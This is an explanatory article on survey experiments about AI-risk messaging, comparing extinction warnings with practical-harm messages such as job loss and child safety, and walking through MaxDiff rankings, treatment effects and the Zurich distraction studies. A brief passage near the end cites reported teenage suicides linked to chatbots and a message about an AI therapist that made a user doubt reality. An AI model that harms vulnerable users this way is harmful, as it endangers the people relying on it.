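# Existential-risk and practical-harm messages about AI: what survey experiments show about persuasion

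## What message experiments on AI risk measure

Campaigners who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to raise the subject with the public. Some lead with the possibility that AI could end humanity, while others start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children and rising power bills. Researchers, pollsters and campaign groups have tried to settle the question with polls, ranking exercises and message experiments. In a message experiment, researchers randomly give people different messages and compare their later answers or actions.

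In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for emphasizing AI's visible harms. They say that three years of prominent extinction warnings have produced no mass movement, and that people act on what feels close to their own lives. They think laws passed to address visible harms (safety testing before release, independent audits, liability) would also guard against larger dangers.

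The opposite answer is that people respond to the gravest risks once someone explains them, and that a campaign about smaller harms may win only minor remedies. Noah Wilson, who calls for a mass movement on AI safety, reports that 79% of participants in his pilot study said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with his material. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

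Part of the disagreement is about audience, since an argument can persuade a legislator in a meeting but fail with a voter scrolling past it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, favors messages about visible harms for the general public. It also credits the campaign group ControlAI with using the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures.

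### Three types of message

An existential-risk message is a warning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One example is "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", a slogan that Trippenbach and colleagues discuss. A catastrophic-risk message, such as "Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon", concerns mass harm short of extinction. A practical-harm message, such as "AI could take over your job", concerns harm that is happening now or could happen soon.

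Warnings about AI-designed weapons are hard to classify as either existential risk or practical harm. An AI-designed nerve agent could kill on a catastrophic scale, but a person would release it, so people can take the warning seriously without believing that a machine could ever act against its makers. Trippenbach and colleagues treated weapons of mass destruction as a separate theme from existential risk. Stories about these weapons can also focus on harm to one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, another LessWrong post, reports a test in which the most compelling narrative had a single identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so a harm can be vivid even if it hasn't happened yet.

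Job loss is also a borderline case, because it counts as a practical harm but much of the loss that people fear has not happened. Respondents in the research that Trippenbach and colleagues describe often brought up their job prospects, although American unemployment was 4.2%.

Researchers also use "existential" and "catastrophic" loosely. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, asked whether attention to existential threats distracts people from present harms. In their abstract, carried by Neuroscience News, they describe the existential-threat headlines as depicting AI "as a catastrophic risk". Anyone comparing studies has to check the wording participants saw, because a theme's label may not match it.

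### Polls and ratings

An agreement poll measures how many people endorse a statement at a given moment, and can also show which groups endorse it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

A poll question can prompt a worry that people did not have before. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans and Dutch people to name, in their own words, the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. Surveys can also measure salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked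 AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Even a trend in a poll is hard to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, and both cite Seismic's research. Measuring a trend requires asking comparable people the same question each time. And if concern has fallen while extinction warnings multiplied, a poll can't show whether the warnings caused the fall, slowed it, or had nothing to do with it.

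Ratings measure reactions to the message more directly. Researchers show people a text and ask how convincing they find it (perceived persuasiveness) or how much they believe it or its source (credibility). Some researchers collect ratings continuously. In a dial test, for example, participants turn a dial to record their reactions as they hear a script. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* (2026) combined real-time testing of five policy messages with focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults.

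Ratings of how effective a message seems are cheap to collect and carry some information. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. This could arise because good messages change minds, or because people give high ratings to messages they already agree with. The US National Communication Association gives the example of smokers who are already trying to quit, whose high ratings of an anti-smoking advertisement may reflect their own plans more than the advertisement. People can also be wrong about what would influence them, as *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) found in a trial of climate messages on over 350,000 Facebook users.

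### Forced-choice ranking

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, makes respondents choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them give every message top marks. A respondent sees a small set of messages, picks the most and least compelling, and then does the same with another set. Trippenbach and colleagues gave each respondent 15 sets of four, drawn at random from 18 messages, so each respondent saw each message about three times on average.

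Suppose a researcher has four messages, about children, jobs, weapons and power bills, and shows one respondent every possible set of three.

| Messages shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children, jobs, power bills | Children | Power bills |
| Children, jobs, weapons | Children | Jobs |
| Jobs, weapons, power bills | Jobs | Power bills |
| Children, weapons, power bills | Children | Weapons |

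A simple score for each message is

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown.

Each message appeared three times. Children scores (3 − 0)/3 = 1, jobs (1 − 1)/3 = 0, weapons (0 − 1)/3 = −0.33 and power bills (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. The respondent put weapons above jobs in one set and below jobs in another. Real respondents are inconsistent in this way too, which is one reason for asking several times. Averaging over everyone in the sample gives each message its overall score. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret an average of zero to mean that, as with jobs here, people picked the message as best and as worst about equally often.

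The four scores always add up to zero when every message appears equally often, because each set produces exactly one best and one worst. So one message's score can rise only if another's falls. The scores would be the same whether our respondent found all four messages convincing or all four silly. If the researcher replaced the power-bills message with a stronger one, the other messages' scores would probably fall even if nobody thought less of them.

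This makes MaxDiff a good tool for a campaigner who has to choose one slogan from a dozen, but it doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. Extinction came last among the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested on American adults. An extinction message could still persuade people, just less than the alternatives.

### Random exposure with a control group

To measure a message's effect, researchers need to know how the people who saw it would have answered without it. They can't observe this directly, so they estimate it by randomly choosing who sees the message and comparing the answers of those who do with the answers of those who don't. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, politics and prior opinions, so any later difference between them comes from either the message or chance.

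Studies without a comparison group leave more explanations open. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after the event. This design can show whether answers shifted, and whether they shifted more among newcomers to the subject. But it has no group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk, and people who attend a book talk are unlikely to be typical listeners. Wilson's 79% is even weaker evidence of an effect, because it is the share of people who said their concern had risen. Some may have given the answer they thought he wanted, since the text they had just read was plainly meant to alarm them.

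The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. In another invented example, a computer randomly assigns 1,000 people to two groups of 500. One group reads a short text about AI and jobs, and the other, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then rates their support for an AI regulator from 0 to 100. The readers average 64 and the control group averages 60, so the estimated treatment effect is 64 − 60 = 4 points.

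How much of that could be luck? It depends on how widely individual answers vary and on how many people took part. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 25 points in both groups, then

standard error = √(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 1.6 points,

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.1 points. The data fit a true effect of anything from about 1 point to about 7. With only 200 people in each group the margin would be 4.9 points, and the researcher could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

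Comparing two messages is harder than comparing one message with nothing. Suppose a third group of 500 reads about extinction and averages 62. The extinction text then has an effect of 2 points, give or take 3.1, which cannot be distinguished from zero, whereas the jobs text's effect of 4 points can. The experiment still has not shown that the two texts differ, because the gap between them is also 2 points, with the same margin of 3.1. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 people per group.

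This is not a fussy point, because real differences between messages tend to be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 kinds of variation, such as telling a story or not, and stressing gains or losses. The average differences were real but small. Those variations mostly concern the form of a message, and a change of subject from extinction to jobs might matter more, but a researcher would be unwise to plan on it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed in a funding application on the website Manifund to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight conditions each. That is at most 200 people per condition, the size at which the invented 4-point effect disappears into its margin. (The trial it went on to run in Britain had 3,467 participants, according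 to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.)

Random assignment has limits. Participants read messages that many of them would never have clicked on outside the experiment. A single text represents a whole theme, so a badly written paragraph about extinction can make the theme seem less persuasive than it is. Effects also fade, and a survey that ends five minutes after the message cannot measure how fast.

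### Five outcomes

The studies also differ in what they measure after the message.

| Outcome | A question or count that would record it |
| --- | --- |
| Belief | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" |
| Concern | "How worried are you about AI taking jobs in your area?" |
| Policy support | "Should the law require safety tests before a company releases an AI system?" |
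| Intention to act | "Would you write to your representative about AI?" |
| Action | The number of people who sign a real petition when the researcher offers one |

A message can change one of these measures without changing the others. Someone may come to believe that extinction is possible and still worry more about paying rent. A message can also affect support for different policies in different ways. In an experiment by Abel Brodeur and co-authors on AI's energy use, negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies.

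The widest gap is between concern and action. Social Change Lab describes a "mobilization gap" in which majorities tell pollsters that they worry about AI and want stronger regulation, but very few of them join anything. Mobilization here means moving people to act, for example to contact a representative. Because of this gap, Social Change Lab's plan included tangible actions, such as signing a petition, as well as questions about what people intended to do.

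Comparing how many people take different actions can mislead when the actions require different amounts of effort. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the roughly 300 people who marched in London in February 2026 with PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition about one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The difference may well reflect the pull of a local grievance, but the two numbers cannot establish that, because signing takes a minute while marching takes a day. A fair test would offer the same petition to people who had read different messages.

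### Backlash

Critics of extinction messages sometimes suggest that these messages push people away from the cause. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) strictly define such backlash as occurring when a person's attitude after a message is further from the position it supports than it would have been without the message. For example, a text in favour of AI regulation causes backlash if it leaves a reader less favourable to regulation than they would otherwise have been.

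By this standard, a low rating, last place in a MaxDiff ranking and a treatment effect of zero do not count as backlash. Trippenbach and colleagues write that trying to build a movement around catastrophic risk may be "even counterproductive", but a ranking of messages against each other has no control group, so it cannot test that claim. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for the psychological mechanisms they propose, such as people's tendency to avoid reminders of death.

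Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the message, so they have to look for backlash in group averages. If the average effect is opposite to the one intended, and the estimate is precise enough, then at least some people moved the wrong way. An average effect in the intended direction does not rule out backlash, however. The hypothetical 4-point effect would also appear if 70% of readers moved up by 10 points and 30% moved down by 10.

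Guess and Coppock ran three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found no evidence of backlash even among people whose prior views the information contradicted. In the two studies with a follow-up survey, the information's effects were somewhat smaller but still present at least ten days later. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections to the journal version, none of which changes a conclusion. The experiments did not concern AI, but they suggest that a claim of backlash needs evidence beyond people's dislike of a message.

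Two practices affect how much to trust such evidence. Preregistration means publicly filing the design and planned analyses before collecting data, so that researchers cannot quietly pick the most striking result afterwards. Guess and Coppock did this for two of their three experiments and flagged one gun-control analysis as outside the plan. Subgroup analysis means estimating the treatment effect separately for parts of the sample, such as conservatives or parents. Researchers naturally use it to look for a backlash that the overall average conceals, but each subgroup has a wider margin of error because it is smaller than the whole sample, and each extra group adds another chance of a false positive. A researcher who tests twenty separate groups, with no real effect in any of them, should expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

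## Headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits: the Zurich experiments

An existential-risk message that makes readers more worried about extinction, as intended, could still set back campaigns against AI's present harms. If people can only worry about AI so much, they may become less worried about biased hiring software or deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

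If the hypothesis is right, a group that warns about extinction undermines groups that warn about harms to jobs or children, even if it supports them. If the hypothesis is wrong, campaigners can choose messages by how well they persuade, and a group whose extinction warnings fail to persuade has mostly wasted its own money.

### Who argued that extinction warnings distract

The worry that misguided fears about AI may divert resources is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article in *Nature* by Crawford and Calo. It became a public dispute in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

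Critics responded quickly. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In June a *Nature* editorial, which the essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, complained in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from the exploited labour, stolen data and energy use behind today's systems.

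Some critics also suspected a motive behind the existential-risk narrative, arguing that it suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi cite Hanna and Bender's 2023 essay in Scientific American for this argument.

These critics had differing concerns. The bioethicist Jecker (2024) argued that the "headline-grabbing" character of existential risk diverts attention from sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers. A survey experiment can test whether members of the public stop caring about present harms, but not whether existential risk takes ministers' time, research funding or front-page space away from those harms.

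### The headlines and the questions

Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening texts. One group saw only headlines about existential threats from AI, another saw only headlines about immediate dangers, and another saw only headlines about what AI does well. A control group saw no headlines. (Despite the abstract's wording, the body of the article calls the first set existential, so "existential-risk headlines" is the better name here.)

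Gilardi and other colleagues had distinguished four narratives about generative AI in a comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to the University of Stuttgart's summary, *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), these included warnings about systems beyond human control, warnings about current societal harms such as deepfakes, and the "accelerationist" case that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

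Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. Real headlines differ in tone and political slant as well as in subject, so if participants had reacted differently to a tabloid story about killer robots and a sober report on hiring bias, the difference could have come from the tone or slant as well as the risk described. Rewriting the headlines in one style reduces that problem. It also means that participants read fairly sober prose, so the results may not carry over to sensational slogans.

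The three experiments used the same groups but changed the questions.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date fielded | 1 February 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| Participants | 3,000 American | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | 4,800 American |
| Key ratings | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood and impact (1–10) | Capability (1–5 and 1–10), likelihood and impact (1–10) |
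| Statements rated in each category | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All, in random order |
| Preregistered hypotheses | 18 | 27 | 24 |

All participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and nobody could take part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

Study 1 asked people to rate "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. This wording was muddled, because someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and split the question for Study 2, asking how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 asked the old question and both new ones, partly to see whether the earlier results would hold up.

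### Immediate harms rated as more likely

In every experimental group in Study 3, including the one that had just read about existential threats, participants rated immediate harms higher than existential risks on capability and likelihood. They rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, and Gilardi makes the same point in the University of Zurich's news release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

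"Concerned" is a loose word for what these scales measure. Biased decisions and misinformation already exist, so anyone paying attention should rate them as likelier within ten years than the end of humanity. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, makes this objection, and it seems correct. A low rating doesn't necessarily mean little concern, since people insure their houses against fire even when they think a fire is improbable. Someone who expects a dangerous loss of control in twenty years would also give a low answer to the ten-year question.

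The impact scale also has a ceiling. A respondent who rates mass job losses a 10 cannot rate human extinction any higher, so similar ratings near the top of the scale are weak evidence of which outcome that person would work harder to prevent.

People can also find extinction unlikely and still want governments to act on it, so a low likelihood rating is a poor guide to what they want done. When YouGov showed the Center for AI Safety's sentence to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. These surveys asked different people a different question from the Zurich experiments, so their results don't contradict the Zurich ratings.

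### Effects of the existential-risk headlines

The distraction hypothesis is about the difference between people who read the existential-risk headlines and people who read none. Hoes and Gilardi report these differences as regression coefficients with P values. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The intervals below are reconstructed from the coefficients and P values.

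| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | P | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48, or narrower | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42, or narrower | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31, or narrower | <0.005 | <0.005 |
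| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

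The 95% interval can be reconstructed from an effect and its P value. A P value of 0.27 means that the estimate lies about 1.10 standard errors from zero, so an effect of 0.14 with that P value has a standard error of 0.14/1.10 ≈ 0.13 and a 95% interval of 0.14 ± 0.25. Where the published P value rounds to 0.00, this method gives only the widest interval that fits.

The adjusted P values correct for testing many hypotheses, which matters because the three studies tested 69. The intervals in the table aren't corrected, so one that narrowly excludes zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

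The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks. On the five-point scale, the effect was about a quarter of a point, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range, in both February and June. On the ten-point scale, it was proportionally about half as large and was no longer significant after the correction. All the coefficients the article gives for existential risk come from the capability question, which the researchers had found muddled. It is fair to say that these headlines raise concern about catastrophe, but the evidence is a modest shift on one imperfect measure.

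Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms went up along with ratings of existential risk. They should have fallen if concern about one displaced concern about the other. The ratings lean toward greater concern about immediate harms, but only Study 1's increase holds after correction, so the LessWrong commentary is too confident in saying that the headlines "clearly" increased it. Someone who reads that AI may escape human control might reasonably conclude that it is powerful enough to take jobs as well.

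### The result that went the other way

In Study 2, people who had read the existential-risk headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The distraction hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold. Hoes and Gilardi report the result as a trend and write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though their title states the conclusion more strongly.

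A contrast effect could produce such a fall, because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. The same participants, if anything, rated immediate harms as more likely to happen, so disbelief in those harms is unlikely to explain the fall.

Study 3 repeated the impact question and found a change of +0.11, with an interval that excludes a fall of more than about 0.18 points. It deserves more weight because it was larger and was designed partly as a replication, but it differed from Study 2 in two ways. Participants in Study 3 rated every existential-risk statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one, so the Study 3 control group saw more reminders of extinction while answering. That could have shrunk any difference between the groups. Study 3 also had no British participants, so no study in the series repeated the British half of Study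 2. The unweighted average of the two impact estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which is under 2% of the scale and too small to settle an argument between campaigners.

### Ceilings and doses

Ratings of immediate harms started high, which raises the question of whether they had anywhere to go. A ceiling mostly hides increases. If people already rate misinformation at 9 out of 10, existential-risk headlines can't push the average up much, and neither can headlines about misinformation. They have plenty of room to push it down, though, and the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. The ceiling is therefore a bigger problem for the idea that worries about AI reinforce one another than for the finding that they don't compete. (It could still hide a small fall among the most worried, since a person whose concern drops from overwhelming to merely severe may tick the top box both times.)

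Participants read only five headlines with their opening lines, whereas people who follow the news have seen hundreds of stories about AI, and those who become interested may read a book or attend a lecture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median perceived risk rose from 50% to 70% after a Harvard book talk, though there was no control group. *Paper Summary* describes before-and-after surveys of American and Dutch participants, which also found that single media items about extinction risk raised awareness, especially among women and people with a bachelor's degree.

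Brief exposure to headlines is a fair test if distraction grows in proportion to exposure. The headlines were strong enough to change the capability rating for existential risks, but over the same few minutes the capability rating for immediate harms didn't fall at all. Given that result, a reader would need some reason to think that distraction only sets in later. One possible reason is that years of coverage might crowd out other stories, so that people never hear about a harm. Asking every participant about biased decisions and misinformation reminds them of harms that crowding out would keep them from hearing about.

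Forced choices, such as those in MaxDiff, would test competition more strictly than rating scales do. Studies 1 and 2 did include ranking questions, and participants also rated the importance of other societal issues. The article reports neither set of results because it focuses on capability, likelihood and impact.

No group read both kinds of headline, so the experiments didn't test the effect of presenting them together. The lack of a trade-off is still somewhat encouraging for a campaigner who wants to mention extinction and job losses in the same leaflet.

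### Policy support and political groups

Across the studies, Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition on responsible AI development, willingness to sign it and, in Study 2, support for AI governance. Study 3 dropped these three measures, and the article gives no treatment effects for them. It reports effects only on beliefs about what AI might do, so it cannot show whether existential-risk messages are less effective than others at moving people to act. The headlines' modest effect on beliefs also does not conflict with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last.

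The article has no results by party or ideology either. Balancing a sample for ideology gives liberals and conservatives similar weight in the average, but that average could hide opposite shifts in the two groups. The article also does not separate the British from the American participants in Study 2, although that split might help explain the fall in perceived impact. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited the data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers can run these comparisons. The results would be exploratory, with wide margins of error because the subgroups are smaller.

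### Replies to the study

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay that questioned extinction as a priority, called the Zurich study a nice paper and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. In the remarks, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason.

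Narayanan distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the second kind hasn't happened either. As an example, he cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and says that since then, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, despite a general reluctance to cooperate. The LessWrong commentary claims instead that the ethics campaign has damaged the safety campaign, to the point where the word "safety" repels the administration and many in Congress. Both claims are informed observers' interpretations, and neither comes with data.

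Some critics of extinction talk have not changed their minds. In September 2025, five months after the article appeared, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that outsized attention to superintelligence undermines the governance of models already in use. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously but won't make them its sole focus. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, contrasts the Zurich findings with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas obscure documented harms. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This is about right, since a government may neglect one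 of two problems that the public cares about equally.

Two commenters on LessWrong raised further doubts. One suspected that the finding holds for people with a passing interest in AI, while committed members of each camp often dismiss the other's concerns. The experiments can't test this, since they sampled ordinary users of a survey website and reported averages. The other commenter pointed out that concern about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, even if the reverse doesn't happen. The design addresses this better than the commenter recognized, because one group read only about immediate dangers and then rated existential risks. The article doesn't report a coefficient for that comparison, but it can be estimated from the archived data.

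Participants gave all of these answers in the first half of 2024, when existential risk from AI was, for most of them, a matter of speculation and film plots. The events of 2026 may have changed both their starting beliefs and what a headline about losing control of AI brings to mind. If people now find such a loss more plausible, five headlines might add less to their concern, or might frighten them more. Repeating Study 3 with the same headlines and questions would show whether the small effects of 2024 still hold.

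## Eighteen short messages ranked by American adults

The Zurich experiments tested whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but campaigners with room for only one sentence also have to choose which warning to use. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 American adults to rank short messages about AI using the MaxDiff method. Respondents ranked messages about jobs highest, followed by those about children, and put those about extinction last.

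The study is by the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In *On the Razor's Edge*, a press release about its five-country survey, the Seismic Foundation says it uses media and data to raise awareness and encourage action. So the researchers work in campaigning and communications, and they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They had already argued, from polls and psychology, that extinction was the wrong theme, and they present the test as validating that view. They posted the paper as a non-peer-reviewed preprint on 9 November 2025, and a second version three days later.

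### The design

The team tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. It kept all eighteen similar in length so that no theme would rank higher just because its messages said more. Some messages stated a risk, some appealed to consensus or to what other people think, and some told a very short story. One story, on mental health, read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

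The respondents came from five online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The team set demographic quotas and then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Each respondent faced 15 sets of four messages, so the number of times each message appeared was

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543,

or about 3.3 times per respondent. Any two particular messages appeared side by side in about 625 sets.

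How precise does that make the scores? Suppose people chose at random. They would pick a given message as best in a quarter of its showings and as worst in another quarter, so each showing would add +1, 0 or −1 to the total, with a variance of 0.5. The standard error of the message's score would be

√(0.5 / 3,543) ≈ 0.012,

and the 95% margin of error would be about 0.023, on a scale from −1 to +1. This calculation treats every showing as fresh evidence, although people tend to repeat themselves. If their repeat answers added nothing, the margin would be about 0.043, and weighting would widen it a little more. For the full sample, then, luck in who took part can explain only small gaps between messages.

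### The order of the themes

| Theme | Result in the full sample | Groups in which it did comparatively well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Second, with the least spread | Women; people aged 65 and over with adult children; non-parents, who ranked it second |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
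| Inequality | Leaned towards "least persuasive" | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Leaned towards "least persuasive", largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this order to people responding to what feels concrete and immediate. The top and bottom of the table fit, but the middle doesn't. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality and mental health, although inequality and mental illness are part of ordinary life and few Americans have encountered nerve agents or engineered viruses.

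Familiarity may explain the ranking about as well. The team suspects that inflation and rising living costs helped the jobs messages by making job loss feel close. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), American voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which an elite uses new technology to rig an already rigged system further against them. A respondent who already thinks this way will probably find a jobs message compelling but may have little left to be persuaded of, so the top-ranked message may not be the one that changes the most minds.

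The therapist message accounts for the mental-health theme's entire negative score. The theme's other two messages averaged zero, so with a better third message, mental health could have finished around the middle of the table.

The same could be true of extinction. Although 3,543 showings are enough to measure the appeal of a particular sentence well, the test included only three extinction messages, and adding respondents would not change that. A campaigner who applies the result to the whole theme is assuming that those three sentences are typical of what a good writer could do with it.

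The three messages about children had the lowest variance, and the team concludes that the theme works whatever the wording. That may be right, but three scores give only a rough estimate of spread. If the messages were a random sample of all possible messages about children, and their scores were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to about six times it.

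The team also claims that theme matters more than tactic. Within the jobs and children themes, plain statements of risk did better than appeals to consensus or vivid stories. This is useful advice for a first draft, but with three messages per theme, each combination of theme and tactic rests on very few sentences. The results therefore can't show whether storytelling is a weak tactic or the stories tested were weak examples of it.

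### Age groups and Trump voters

The paper's abstract overstates the results when it describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Most groups ranked it worst or second worst of the six themes, but those aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The general pattern still suggests that extinction messages have no large natural audience among voters.

Building a youth campaign on that fourth place would be a mistake. If people aged 18 to 24 made up about 12% of the sample, roughly their share of American adults, there were fewer than 130 of them. The margin of error on each message's score would be nearly three times as wide as in the full sample, so neighbouring themes could easily swap places. Fourth place also means only that young people liked two other themes less.

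Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a worldview focused on security. They also suspect that international tension raised scores for these messages overall, and note that their fieldwork took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

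The Trump voters' preference for messages about weapons could also come from how MaxDiff works. Its scores are relative, so a group that dislikes messages about inequality gives other themes higher scores. Trump voters could therefore rank weapons higher than other voters do without being more worried about them. A poll asking both groups how worried they are would settle this.

For a campaigner whose real concern is mass harm, the weapons result is still the most useful part of the ranking. It suggests that a catastrophic-risk message can compete with practical-harm messages, at least among conservatives and older people, if the danger is a weapon in human hands. (Whether such a message wins support for controls on AI developers, or just for tougher treatment of terrorists, is a separate question that the ranking can't answer.)

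Longer messages about weapons may work differently from single sentences. The nerve-agent story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* did well by focusing on one victim. The paper extends earlier findings that people respond more to a single person in need than to large numbers or statistics. It describes this as a problem for anyone warning about existential risk, because billions of future victims have no names or faces. But respondents disliked the therapist message, which also spoke in one person's voice. A single person's story evidently isn't enough, and perhaps readers need more than one line to care what happened to somebody.

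### Child safety and chatbot-linked suicides

Messages about children have a broad appeal that the averages don't fully convey. Even non-parents ranked the theme second, and the team regards child safety as a bipartisan concern. A campaign that needs votes from both parties might therefore reasonably choose messages about children over messages about jobs, although jobs ranked first overall.

News reports linking two teenagers' suicides to chatbots probably contributed to this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, as examples of the worst that AI could do. Setzer's case drew wide coverage in October 2024 and Raine's in August 2025, about two months before the message test.

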